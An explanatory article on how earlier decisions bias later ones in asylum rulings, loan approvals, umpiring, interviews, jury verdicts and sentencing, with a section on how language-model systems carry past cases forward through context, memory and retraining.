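# How earlier decisions bias later ones in high-stakes judgments by people and AI systems

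## Consecutive decisions and how bias between them is measured

Suppose two people with equally strong asylum claims appear before the same American immigration judge. The judge hears one just after granting asylum to an unrelated applicant, and the other just after denying it to another. If their chances of being granted asylum differ, the difference comes from the order in which the cases were heard.

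Asylum judges, parole boards, loan officers and examiners decide many separate cases in a row, and economists and psychologists have studied for decades whether the decision in one case influences the next. Companies now use language models, AI systems that read and write text, to decide similar series of cases (refund requests, insurance claims, student answers, flagged comments), so the same question applies to these models.

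Path dependence is the general name for this problem, in which the outcome of a case depends not only on its merits but also on which cases the decision maker took before it and how those went. The asylum seekers above are an example if their odds differ. The dependence is negative when a favourable ruling makes the next favourable ruling less likely, as when a judge who has just granted asylum is a little harder on the next applicant. It is positive when a favourable ruling makes another more likely, as when a loan officer who has just approved one file approves the next more readily.

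Those terms describe a pattern in the rulings but don't explain its cause. One possible cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that in a random sequence a run of one outcome makes the other outcome due. A judge with this belief would expect a weak claim after three strong ones, even before opening the file. Slides for *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2015) compare a sequence of coin flips as people tend to imagine it, THTHTTHTHHTTHTTHHTHTT, with a real one, THTHTHHHHHTHHTTTTTHHT. The imagined sequence never has more than two identical flips in a row, while the real one has five heads in a row and, a little later, five tails.

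Another candidate is the contrast effect, in which a case looks weaker after a strong one and stronger after a weak one. For example, a decent loan application seems poor straight after an excellent one. Anchoring instead pulls later judgments toward the number or verdict that the decision maker saw first, so an examiner who gave the first essay 80 marks drifts toward 80 for the essays that follow. Anchoring on earlier verdicts produces positive dependence, while the gambler's fallacy and the contrast effect both produce negative dependence. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) distinguish these two by timing. The gambler's fallacy shifts expectations before the next case arrives, while the contrast effect arises only once the decision maker has seen both cases. The two are hard to tell apart in a record of outcomes because it doesn't show when the shift happened.

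### Testing for dependence

Let Y(t) be 1 when the decision maker rules favourably on case number t, and 0 otherwise. The basic test is a regression of each ruling on the one before:

Y(t) = b0 + b1·Y(t−1) + controls + error

The coefficient b1 is the change in the probability of a favourable ruling when the last ruling was favourable instead of unfavourable. A value of −0.04 means that a grant makes the next grant four percentage points less likely. (For scale, Chen and colleagues estimate a drop of up to 3.3 points for asylum judges, and larger drops for some loan officers.)

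If a court hears cases in random order, the strength of one claim doesn't predict the strength of the next. If each ruling also depends only on merit, the previous ruling doesn't predict the current one, and b1, the regression coefficient on the previous ruling, is zero after controlling for how often the judge says yes. A nonzero b1 means that either the order wasn't random or the rulings depended on something besides merit. Most of the work in a good study goes into showing that the second explanation is the right one.

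Immigration courts hear cases in an order fairly close to random. Each court assigns cases at random among its judges, about eight on average, and each judge hears them in the order they arrive. Strong claims can still arrive close together, for instance after a war breaks out. This pushes b1 upward, so studies can understate negative dependence or overstate positive dependence. Chen and colleagues control for such waves using the recent grant rates of the other judges in the same court.

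When cases are not in random order, the sequence of rulings alone is little evidence that earlier decisions biased later ones. *AMEL* (2026) studied language models that judge items in one long conversation. In one arrangement, the clear-yes items came first, the ambiguous ones in the middle and the clear-no items last. The share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 at the start to 1.0 by the fourteenth of 21 items, which *AMEL* attributes to the model's own earlier answers. But the share would also have risen if the model had judged every item purely on merit. *AMEL* also compared this arrangement with an interleaved order and found a significant difference in the results, which is better evidence of bias.

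A regression coefficient is hard to picture, so Chen and colleagues convert it into a reversal rate: the estimated share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the influence of earlier rulings. Let a be the base rate, the share of all cases that end favourably, and assume that it would stay the same without the bias. After a denial, the chance of a grant is a − b1·a. With a negative b1 that is too high by −b1·a. After a grant, the chance is a + b1·(1−a), too low by −b1·(1−a). Denials make up a share 1−a of the preceding rulings and grants a share a. Weighting the two errors accordingly gives

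reversal rate = −2·b1·a·(1−a)

With b1 = −0.04 and a = 0.5, the chance of a grant is 52% after a denial and 48% after a grant, each two percentage points from the 50% base rate. The formula gives 2 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2% of decisions. At a base rate of 0.29, the average in the asylum data, the same coefficient gives about 1.6%. For positive dependence, the formula has no minus sign.

This is a net figure, so if earlier rulings push some cases up and others down, the effects cancel in b1 and the formula doesn't count them. Not every reversal is an error, because some turn a wrong ruling into a right one. Where researchers know the correct answer, as they do for baseball pitches and old loans, they can estimate the mistakes directly. For a decision maker who is right three times in four, a reversal rate of 2% means roughly one extra mistake per hundred decisions. Researchers can't make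 this calculation for asylum cases because the files don't show which rulings were correct.

Detecting effects this small also takes a lot of data. When decisions are independent, the standard error of b1 is roughly 1/√N for N decisions, so it takes about 2,500 rulings for a coefficient of −0.04 to be two standard errors from zero.

### How the test can mislead

Pooling the records of lenient and harsh judges creates spurious positive dependence between consecutive decisions. Chen and colleagues describe a four-year period in the New York court when two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10% of their cases and three others in over 80%. If one judge grants 10% of cases and another grants 80%, with equal caseloads, and both ignore their earlier rulings, the chance of a grant in the combined record is 72% after a grant and 23% after a denial. This is because a grant probably came from the lenient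 judge, who also made the next ruling. The estimate of b1 is therefore near +0.5, even though neither judge's earlier rulings affected later ones.

An obvious repair is to measure each judge separately. With short records this overshoots and creates negative dependence instead, as coin flips show. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times, writes down every flip that comes straight after a head, and works out the share of heads among the flips on paper. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, list the eight equally likely sequences:

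| Three flips | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average over the six sequences that have a share is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. The table contains eight flips that follow a head, four of them heads and four tails. But averaging by sequence gives HHH, which has two recorded flips, both heads, the same weight as THT, which has one, a tail. A researcher who calculated this share for each judge and then averaged over judges would find negative dependence in independent rulings. Weighting each sequence by its number of recorded flips shrinks the bias, and the remaining bias vanishes as the number of sequences grows.

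The error generally shrinks as sequences get longer but grows as the streaks get longer. In 100 fair flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 35%. The error went unnoticed for decades in well-known research on the "hot hand" in basketball. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded in 1985 that players have no hot hand, but Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the calculation and found one in the same data.

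Subtracting each person's own average from their decisions creates a related bias, making independent decisions look negatively correlated. If the mean of n independent decisions by one person is subtracted from each, the remainders must add up to zero, so when one is high the others are, on average, slightly low. A sum that is always zero has zero variance, so the n variances and n(n−1) covariances must cancel, which forces the correlation between any two remainders to be −1/(n−1). This is −0.2 for six decisions and −0.002 for 420, about the average number per judge in the asylum data. The latter is small, but not negligible when the effects being measured are a percentage point or less.

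For this reason, Chen and colleagues leave judges' personal averages (which economists call fixed effects) out of their main estimates. They instead control for how many of the judge's last five rulings were grants and for the judge's grant rate in comparable cases, excluding the current one. But if a judge reacted equally to each of the last five rulings, b1 would be zero, because the count of grants would account for the whole reaction. The regression therefore detects only the extra weight the judge gives the latest ruling. This limitation matters more for an AI system whose input includes all its earlier answers.

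The same arithmetic applies to any set of cases fixed in advance. In the experiment with loan officers, according to the slides by Chen and colleagues, each session had six files, four from loans that performed and two from loans that didn't. After a good loan, three of the remaining five are good; after a bad one, four of the five are. Loan quality therefore tends to alternate. The expected coefficient on the previous loan's quality is −0.2, and the measured ones were between −0.13 and −0.20. An officer who judged every loan correctly would appear to show the gambler's fallacy. Controlling for the current loan's quality changed the estimates for officers' decisions very little, which suggests that the alternation explains little of the measured bias.

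AI evaluations can have the same problem. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) applies the previous-decision test to three language models, each of which rated the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted a proposal 6.4 percentage points less often after an acceptance than after a rejection. A judge that ruled only on merit, and always gave the same proposal the same verdict, would still show a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. Arithmetic could therefore account for up to about half of the raw difference, though the 95% interval for that difference, 3.9 to 8.9 points, lies just above 3.4.

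### How AI systems carry cases forward

Unlike a judge, who cannot help remembering the last hearing, a language model keeps nothing from one case to the next unless a program supplies the text again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation with every request. (An experimental feature stores the conversation on the server but deletes it within an hour of its last use.) If the program sends each case without earlier cases or answers, the model has no previous ruling to react to. Path dependence therefore requires a channel that carries earlier cases or answers into later requests, and developers build four kinds for other purposes.

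The simplest arrangement is a shared context, where several cases go to the model in one conversation and it can read its earlier answers. Developers often do this to save money, since they then send the instructions only once. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Judged in Company* that when a model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, it has already read the other 24 items and eleven verdicts of its own. Unlike a judge, who has not yet read the later files, the model can be influenced by later items as well as earlier ones, so a regression on the previous ruling captures only part of the influence.

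Xie and Alanwar use a more direct test, which courts could not run. They give a model the same 2,000 items several times, in different random batches, and count the decisions that change. They compare this count with the number of decisions that change after trivial edits, such as renaming the items' labels. If an item gets a favourable verdict in a share p of random batches, its verdict differs between two batches with probability 2p(1−p), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.095 at p = 0.95. Items with p near 0.5 are close calls, which the same decision maker could decide either way if asked repeatedly. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) narrows the comparison further, to pairs of conversations that differ by one token (a word or piece of a word), so any change in the later answer must come from that token.

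A memory store is a record outside the model from which a program fetches past cases to show the model when a new case arrives. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, keeps files between conversations, and the model checks them before it starts a task such as a customer-service ticket. If the program selects cases by their similarity to the new one, a fetched case may be a year old. The predictor in the regression should then be the ruling in the fetched case, which may not be the ruling made just before the new one.

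A retrieved past case has two parts, the facts and the recorded outcome, which is the decision stored with them. Either part might influence the new decision, and the recorded outcome can be wrong. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the two parts separately. In one test case, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. The model sees three near-copies of the request with a few details altered, and the experimenters switch the recorded outcomes from denial to approval while keeping the facts the same. They can also remove the outcomes and swap the facts.

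The store also grows out of the system's own rulings. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes this as a loop of two equations, which in simplified form are:

decision(t) = f(case(t), whatever the system fetches from memory(t))

memory(t+1) = g(memory(t), case(t), decision(t), feedback)

An early mistake can therefore become part of the record that later cases draw on.

Records eventually outgrow what a model can take in at once, and many systems condense them into a written summary that they keep updating. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service that replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary written by the model, and can do so again when the conversation grows long. In Du's example, a returns desk system handles hundreds of requests and condenses them into a rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express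 replacement. The next decision then relies on the rule instead of the individual cases, and the rule may not show whether it is based on five cases or five hundred. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, studied one step of this process separately by having models write a lesson after a reliable tool failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and chose a tool, and with some models the chance failure influenced the choice.

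When a developer retrains a model on last year's rulings, perhaps including the system's own, the rulings change the model's internal weights and leave no text to inspect. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) classes this as parametric memory, as opposed to token-level memory, which is stored as readable text. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes feeding decisions back in as input as a feedback loop, which can perpetuate or even reinforce a bias despite efforts to correct it. In lending, the data are also incomplete, because a bank sees repayment only from the people it approved and never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

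In the experiments of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeatedly training a model on its own outputs usually left a trait unchanged or weakened it. Amplification did occur with a method that trains a model to prefer some answers over others, when each cycle built on the previous version of the model. It stopped occurring when each cycle started from the original model.

A fixed scoring model that sees one file at a time has none of these channels. A bank's credit formula, for example, turns income, debts and payment history into a score, and the same file gets the same score regardless of who applied before. A language model that starts each case in a fresh context is similar, except that its answers to the same case can vary because text generation usually involves some chance. This variation is unrelated to earlier cases.

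## The view that decision makers lean against their last ruling

Unlike a credit formula, asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires are more likely to decide a case one way if they decided the previous one the other way, according to Chen and colleagues. They attribute this negative dependence mainly to the gambler's fallacy. Their evidence that the dependence exists is stronger than their evidence about its cause, and studies of job interviews and criminal sentencing fit the contrast effect better.

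### Asylum judges

An asylum hearing in an American immigration court typically lasts several hours. The applicant, who almost always has a lawyer, must prove a well-founded fear of persecution. A government lawyer argues the other side, and a single judge decides. Applicants who lose face deportation, and some have reason to fear prison, torture or death at home. Chen and colleagues obtained records for 1985 to 2013 through a freedom-of-information request. They dropped judges and courts with few cases, and kept only rulings that had a known order and followed another by the same judge on the same or the previous working day. This left 150,357 decisions by 357 judges in 45 courts.

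Judges have little chance to arrange their dockets because the queue is nearly random. Some cases do get out of order, for example when an applicant files on an additional issue, but this is usually because of something the applicant did, often months before the ruling. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the strength of claims could explain the result, predicting it from facts in the file such as nationality, family size and whether the applicant had a lawyer. Claims that followed a grant were predicted to be slightly stronger than claims that followed a denial. Judges who ruled purely on merit would therefore have granted asylum a little more often after a grant, but these judges granted it less often. The check can't cover strengths that the files don't record, but those would have to alternate from case to case to produce the result, and there is no reason to expect that in a random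 queue.

In the full sample the effect is tiny, about half a percentage point, and the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero. By the reversal-rate formula it amounts to roughly 0.2% of decisions. It grows as Chen and colleagues narrow the sample:

| Sample | Decisions | Change in the chance of a grant after a grant |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 150,357 | −0.5 points |
| Only non-extreme judges | 80,733 | −1.1 points |
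| ... and the previous case was on the same day | 36,389 | −1.6 points |
| ... and the previous claim was of the same type | 23,990 | −3.3 points |

Non-extreme judges are those who grant between 20% and 80% of comparable claims, not counting the current one. A judge who denies nearly everyone from a certain country makes few rulings that an earlier case could change. Claims are either affirmative, where the applicant came forward voluntarily, or defensive, where the applicant seeks asylum after the government has started deportation proceedings. In the narrowest sample, Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of decisions would have been different without the bias.

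Cutting a sample until the effect grows is risky, because a researcher who tries enough cuts will find a large effect by chance. Each of these cuts has a sensible reason, but the evidence supports some better than others. In the online appendix, non-extreme judges differ significantly from extreme ones, and pairs of the same type differ significantly from mixed pairs, but the difference between same-day and next-day pairs is not significant. When the previous same-day case was of the other type, the estimate has the opposite sign (+1.7 points, not reliably different from zero). The 3.3-point estimate therefore describes about a sixth of the decisions, not asylum rulings in general.

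Within that sixth, a grant lowered the chance of the next grant by 6.2 percentage points if the two applicants had the same nationality and by 2.0 points if they had different ones. The drop was 6.8 points among judges who granted between 30% and 70% of comparable claims, and the other judges showed no drop. The chance of a grant was 5.5 points lower after two grants in a row than after two denials, which is a large change when the average grant rate is 29%.

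The drop is 4.8 points for judges with less than eight years on the bench and 1.6 points for those with more. Individual judges also improve by a similar amount over their careers, so the difference isn't just due to the worst judges leaving. Chen and colleagues point out that experienced judges may still mistakenly expect a weak claim after several strong ones, but put more trust in what they read in the file.

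### Loan officers and umpires

To study decisions whose correctness they could check, Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper on how pay affects loan officers' judgment. The officers worked at Indian banks and had nearly ten years of banking experience on average. In each session an officer saw six real applications for small-business loans, in random order, and approved or rejected each. The banks had already processed all of them, so the decisions had no effect on any applicant, and the officers knew it.

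A good file was one that the bank had approved and the borrower had repaid without default. A bad one was a loan that had defaulted or an application that the bank had turned down, so for some files the "correct" answer is just the bank's own earlier judgment. Officers matched these answers about 65% of the time. The experimenters randomly assigned each session to one of three pay schemes, in rupees per file:

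| Scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 |

Officers on flat pay were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one, which implies that the order of the files reversed 2.6% of decisions. The effect was close to zero under the two schemes that rewarded accuracy. Among moderate officers, who approved between 30% and 70% of files in their other sessions, the effect was 23 points under flat pay, or 9% of decisions reversed, and about 5 points under each of the accuracy schemes. The control for loan quality shows that these reversals were mistakes rather than reactions to the files.

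The 9% is the study's most striking figure and one of its least precise. It rests on fewer than 300 decisions, because only 222 sessions used flat pay and moderate officers made about a quarter of the decisions in them. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 10 to 35 percentage points. Flat pay is also an odd scheme, since an officer who cared only about money would have approved every file. Still, the comparison between pay schemes answers the objection that officers had good reason to alternate if they worked out that most sessions held four good loans and two bad ones. Officers would have used that knowledge most when accuracy paid most, but the bias was largest when accuracy paid nothing.

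Officers who spent longer on a file were less biased by the previous one. On the fitted curve, the bias is about 13 points for a file viewed for one minute and disappears at a little over four minutes. Officers chose how long to look, so the extra time may not be what reduced the bias.

Baseball is the setting where the right answer is known almost exactly, because a tracking system records where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire has to call the pitch a strike (inside a zone defined by the rules) or a ball (outside it). In almost 900,000 calls that directly followed another call, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, for pitches in the same place. The drop was 3.5 points for pitches within an inch and a half of the edge of the zone and 0.2 points for obvious pitches. Pitchers were slightly more likely to throw a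 true strike after a called strike, so changes in pitching can't explain the result.

### Rabin's model

To explain why a grant would make a denial seem due, Chen and colleagues adapt a model that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2002. In the model, people believe in the "law of small numbers", meaning they expect even a short sequence to resemble the population it is drawn from.

The model works as follows:

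1. In reality, each case is good with probability a, whatever came before.
2. The decision maker instead imagines an urn of N balls, of which a·N are good, and pictures each case as a ball that leaves the urn for good. Say the urn has ten balls, five of them good. The chance that the first case is good is 5/10. If the decision maker judges it good, four good balls remain among nine, and the expected chance for the next case is 44%. If the decision maker judges it bad, the expected chance is 5/9, or 56%. After two good cases it is 3/8, or 38%.
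3. After three cases the decision maker imagines a full urn again.
4. The decision maker then reads the file, which gives a signal S of 1 (looks good) or 0 (looks bad). With probability μ the signal is accurate, and otherwise it is noise. If P is the expectation from the urn, the belief after reading the file is [μS + (1−μ)a]·P/a.
5. If this belief reaches some threshold, the ruling is favourable.

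Suppose half of all cases are good, μ is 0.2 and the file looks good. The decision maker's belief that the case is good is then 1.2 times P, which comes to 53% after a grant and 67% after a denial. If the threshold for granting is 60%, the decision maker grants the case after a denial but not after a grant. The formula is an approximation and can exceed 100% when the signal is very reliable. Removing one ball matters less in a larger urn, and with an infinite urn the decision maker reasons correctly.

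Chen and colleagues derive four predictions. The dependence should be negative unless files are perfectly informative, and it should be stronger for moderate decision makers, after streaks, and when the file is less informative. The data broadly fit these predictions. Moderate judges and loan officers showed more bias, and umpires showed far more on close pitches. However, almost any outside influence would affect a decision more when there is little evidence, so the close pitches are weak support for the urn model in particular. The reaction to streaks is a better test because other explanations predict different reactions.

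### Quotas, learning and fairness

A judge who wants to grant about three claims in ten would also turn down more applicants after a run of grants. None of the three professions had an official quota, and the experimenters told the loan officers that they had none, but people can set quotas for themselves. A related explanation is that decision makers are still learning how strict to be. If they have a rough share of approvals in mind, a run of approvals suggests that their standard is too low.

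If one of the last two rulings was a grant, whether it came first or second matters to someone who feels that a denial is due after a grant, but not to someone who only counts grants. The table below gives the predictions and the measured changes in the chance of a yes, in percentage points, compared with the chance after two noes. The umpire figures are for uninterrupted calls.

| Last two rulings | Gambler's fallacy | Quota | Contrast with the last case only | Asylum judges | Loan officers | Umpires |
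|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, then yes | Largest drop | Largest drop | Drop | −5.5 | −7.5 | −2.1 |
| No, then yes | Medium drop | Smaller drop | Same drop | −3.7 | −3.2 | −1.9 |
| Yes, then no | Smallest drop | Same smaller drop | No drop | −0.8 | −6.9 | −0.7 |

Umpires clearly reacted more to the latest call than to the one before it, which a simple quota doesn't predict. Asylum judges did too, even with the count of grants in their last five rulings held fixed, though the result is borderline (p = 0.05). Loan officers don't fit the theory, because they seem to have reacted more to the older decision than to the latest one. This difference is just about significant in the full sample but shrinks to almost nothing among moderate officers, and Chen and colleagues point to the small sample. They add that officers with a private quota should have followed it most closely when they were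 paid for accuracy, but the effect faded under those conditions.

A quota could still explain the results for judges and umpires if they remembered only their last decision. Learning could also explain them if people gave the latest case far more weight than the rest. But the typical judge in the data had eight years of cases from which to learn how strict to be, and the rulebook defines the strike zone for umpires.

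The bias may also come from a wish to look fair, which takes two forms. In one, the decision maker understands chance but worries that supervisors or voters would see a run of grants as leniency. This can't explain the loan officers' bias, because their home banks received only an overall accuracy score and never saw the order of the decisions. It could still apply to judges, whose rulings have an audience. Baseball offers a hint of it, since umpires' bias was somewhat larger at tense moments and, less certainly, in front of the biggest crowds.

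In the other form, the decision maker tries to make up for a previous ruling. An umpire who has wrongly called a strike might call the next close pitch a ball. If umpires do this, the bias should be largest after mistakes. But it was 0.7 points after an incorrect call and 1.8 points after a correct one, and it was just as large after obvious calls, which gave the umpire no reason to feel guilty.

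### Why contrast remains possible

The asylum column in the table fits a simple contrast effect about as well as it fits the gambler's fallacy. Judges who had just granted a claim were less likely to grant the next one, and whether the ruling before that was a grant or a denial made no reliable difference. The umpires' small reaction to the call before last is harder to explain by contrast, but only if people compare each case with just the previous one. If they also have the case before that in mind, contrast and the gambler's fallacy predict the same ranking of drops.

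Chen and colleagues tried to separate the gambler's fallacy from contrast effects by adding the quality of the previous case to the regression. Suppose a judge grants two claims, one overwhelming and one that barely passes. In the simple urn model, both have the same effect on the next case, since each removes one good ball. If the judge is contrasting cases, the overwhelming claim should hurt the next applicant more. They found no such extra harm among judges or loan officers.

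For judges, this is weak evidence against contrast. Case quality is estimated from a few facts, such as nationality and legal representation, and the judge's own ruling may well be a better guide to how strong the claim seemed in court. If so, the coefficient on the previous ruling would itself pick up the contrast effect. The loan test is more persuasive because it uses the officers' own ratings of each file. But a more elaborate version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people react more strongly when they are surer that the last case was good, would produce the same pattern as contrast. The fallacy could also cause a contrast effect, because someone who expects a weak case may then see one.

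In a draft from March 2015, Chen and colleagues listed contrast among the explanations that fit the evidence less well. By 2016 they wrote that they could not completely rule it out. The later wording fits their data better. The cause makes no difference to the person whose case comes next, but it matters for predicting when the bias will appear. The bias depends on the previous ruling if the gambler's fallacy is responsible, and on how good the previous case looked if contrast is.

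### Interviews

Interviews offer a better way to measure the quality of the previous case. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analysed 29,466 interviews for a German government scholarship and 8,423 at a large consulting company. Scholarship evaluators held twelve interviews over a weekend, the company's interviewers usually held three in a day, and the order of candidates was close to random. Three evaluators assessed each candidate independently, so Radbruch and Schiprowski could use the other two evaluators' ratings to measure a candidate's quality and test how it affected the next candidate's assessment. They also preregistered their main analysis of the scholarship data, which removes much of the concern that they chose samples after seeing the results.

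Candidates got worse ratings when the others in their sequence were better, and the candidate immediately before them mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate. After a yes vote, the next candidate's chance of a yes was about 15% lower in the scholarship interviews and 40% lower at the company. These are relative changes, so they can't be compared with the percentage points above. When the previous candidate in one of a candidate's two interviews got an extra yes, that candidate's chance of winning the scholarship or the job fell by about 20%. The scholarship evaluators had instructions to settle their ratings only after meeting everyone, so they could have corrected this, but they mostly didn't.

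Radbruch and Schiprowski favour a contrast effect that works through memory. In their account, an interviewer compares each candidate with a standard formed from remembered candidates, and recent and similar ones come to mind most easily. This would explain why the effect was weaker after longer breaks and stronger when consecutive candidates shared a gender or field of study. They also found that the previous candidate's strength in one kind of skill mainly lowered the next candidate's score for that same kind of skill. This is what one would expect from a comparison, whereas a general feeling that a weak candidate is due would more naturally lower all the scores.

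They conclude that their results rule out simple versions of the gambler's fallacy, though more complicated versions could explain some of them. Their explanation also fits the asylum data, where the bias was three times as large when an applicant had the same nationality as the previous one. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because similar cases are more noticeable and people think in broad categories. The urn model would fit this result only if judges imagined something like a separate urn for each nationality, whereas judges who compare claims would naturally compare those from the same country. The two studies disagree about whether experience reduces the bias, since interviewers who had been through earlier rounds were no less affected.

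As Radbruch and Schiprowski summarise it, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) looked at about 9,000 interviews by 31 interviewers for a business school. An applicant's chance of admission was lower when the interviewer had already favoured a larger share of the applicants seen earlier that day. Simonsohn and Gino think that interviewers treat each day as a separate set and aim for a certain number of yeses in it. Aiming for a daily quota differs from reacting to the last case, but the same interviewer could do both.

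### Comparison with a whole caseload

Judges may also compare a case with everything they have seen in recent months. *Punishing on a Curve* (Leibovitch, 2017) calls this a relative judgment, in which a burglary seems more serious to a judge who mostly sees shoplifting than to one who mostly sees murder. The main evidence is a natural experiment in Pennsylvania, first reported in *Relative judgments* (2016).

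Pennsylvania courts assign criminal cases at random, so over time every judge in a court gets a similar mix. In the first few months, however, some judges get more serious cases by chance. Leibovitch paired newly elected judges who had started in the same district in the same year, one with mostly serious early cases and one with milder ones. State law gives every offence a gravity score from 1 to 14, so the measure of severity didn't depend on the judges' opinions. The caseloads evened out after about three months, and Leibovitch compared the sentences the paired judges gave from then on.

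Judges who had started with milder cases gave sentences two months longer on average, in a sample where the average sentence was eight months. They were also more likely to exceed the range the state's guidelines recommended. The difference took about six months to disappear. In a laboratory study that Leibovitch describes, Spanish students gave the same robber a lighter sentence after reading about four serious crimes than after reading about four minor ones.

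This looks much more like contrast than like the gambler's fallacy. A judge might still feel at the next hearing that a lenient ruling is due, but is unlikely to months later. Learning is a more plausible alternative explanation here than it was for the asylum judges, because every judge in this sample was new to the bench and had to learn what a typical offence looks like from whatever cases arrived. Learning would also explain why the effect fades as judges hear more cases. The Pennsylvania results are therefore good evidence that new judges compare each case with those they have already heard, but weaker evidence that experienced judges do.

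Leibovitch argues that the distortion can become permanent when a court's caseload stays one-sided, as when it hears only minor offences. In Chicago in 2010, for example, domestic violence misdemeanours sometimes received higher sentences than felonies involving similar conduct. Such comparisons between courts are weaker evidence than the natural experiment, because the courts may differ in many other ways.

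A 1934 medical study, which Leibovitch also cites, may be an extreme example of ranking within a group. Doctors examined 389 children to decide who needed their tonsils out. The children whom one doctor cleared went on to a second, and those whom the second cleared went on to a third. Each doctor recommended surgery for about half of the children they saw, although the later groups consisted entirely of children whom a colleague had just judged not to need it. The doctors could have been ranking the children against each other or aiming for a familiar share of operations, and the results fit either explanation.

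Some decision makers, including experienced professionals, lean toward their last ruling instead. Radbruch and Schiprowski cite a 2023 study by Jin and colleagues that found positive dependence in physicians' decisions. Juries at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, also tended to repeat their previous verdict.

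## The view that one ruling pulls the next in the same direction

An eighteenth-century jury at the Old Bailey stayed together for a few days, heard 42 cases on average and had to reach a unanimous verdict in each. The stakes were high, since English law at the time allowed the death penalty even for pickpocketing. In *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making*, Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2019) analysed more than 27,000 of these verdicts by over 900 juries. After a guilty verdict, a jury was between 6.7% and 14.1% more likely to convict the next defendant.

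Positive dependence, in which one ruling makes a similar ruling more likely in the next case, is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found among asylum judges. Evidence for it also comes from prison sentences in Chicago's courts and from experiments in which judges sentenced two unrelated offenders in different orders.

### Juries that repeated their verdicts

*Jury verdicts*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the Old Bailey study, reports that juries convicted 69% of defendants whose case followed a conviction and 59% of those whose case followed an acquittal. The estimates of 6.7% and 14.1% appear to be relative increases, since 14.1 percentage points would exceed the 10-point raw gap. With an average conviction rate of 63%, they come to roughly four and nine percentage points.

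The two estimates differ in how they treat strict and lenient juries. The higher one controls for the recorded facts of each case but compares verdicts across all juries, so the mix of strict and lenient juries inflates it. The lower one compares each jury only with itself, which biases the estimate downward, just as subtracting a judge's own average does. With 42 cases per jury, the expected bias is about −1/41, or −2.4 percentage points. Correcting the lower estimate for this bias gives between six and seven points, so the true effect is probably near the middle of the range. The reversal-rate formula converts this to a reversal rate of about 3% of verdicts.

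The order of the trials matters more here than in the asylum study, because strong cases that arrive together could produce this result on their own. Bindler and Hjalmarsson took the order from the published proceedings and checked it against the court's books. They then compared streaks in the type of offence, the defendant's gender and whether the charge carried the death penalty with streaks in simulated random orders. For the vast majority of juries, the real order looked random.

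That test can't cover the strength of the evidence, which isn't in the data. Bindler and Hjalmarsson think officials at the time knew too little about the cases to sort them that way. This is plausible, but some related trials may still have followed one another, for instance because they shared a witness.

The effect came mainly from the most recent case and was concentrated in pairs of similar cases, which makes some other explanations less likely. A hot courtroom or a bad-tempered day would have affected several verdicts in a row. The result held when Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018) controlled for how far into the session each trial came. Juries with more experienced members were no less affected.

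Bindler and Hjalmarsson favor the explanation that juries wanted to be consistent. A jury that has just convicted one servant of stealing from an employer may find it awkward to acquit the next on similar evidence. But consistency doesn't explain everything they found. Verdicts also tended to match the previous one in dissimilar cases when a non-capital trial followed a capital one. A previous capital case also made juries more likely to convict on a lesser charge, whatever its verdict. They therefore accept that a grim trial may also have had a short-lived emotional effect on the next one.

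### Sentences after a murder

Because the length of a sentence is a number, researchers can measure how far an earlier case shifts a later one. The working paper *Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) studied felony sentencing in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The data cover 117,915 sentences that 56 judges gave between March 2011 and December 2022 to people initially charged with crimes other than first-degree murder. These sentences averaged 756 days in prison, counting probation as zero. First-degree murder carries 20 to 60 years, or life in some cases.

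If a judge has just sentenced a murderer, a contrast effect would shorten the sentence the judge gives a robber next, while anchoring would lengthen it. Srinivasan found that judges gave sentences 97 days longer, or 13% of the average sentence, in the ten days after they sentenced a murderer.

To rule out changes that affected everyone, Srinivasan compared these judges with colleagues in the same courthouse:

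1. Take each murder sentence by a judge who had not sentenced another first-degree murderer in the previous 100 days.
2. Collect that judge's other sentences from the 100 days before and after.
3. Collect the sentences given in the same period by judges in the same courthouse who had no murderer to sentence.
4. Predict each sentence from the defendant's race, gender, age and initial charge, the judge's usual severity, and the time and place.
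5. Subtract the prediction from the actual sentence, and compare the average remainder for the two sets of judges before and after the murder sentence.

Before the murder sentence, the two sets differed by less than five days. A crime wave or a change of policy would have affected both, so neither can easily explain the sudden gap that followed. The effect seems to fade over about 40 days, although sentences in the 90 days after the first ten were still 37 days longer on average.

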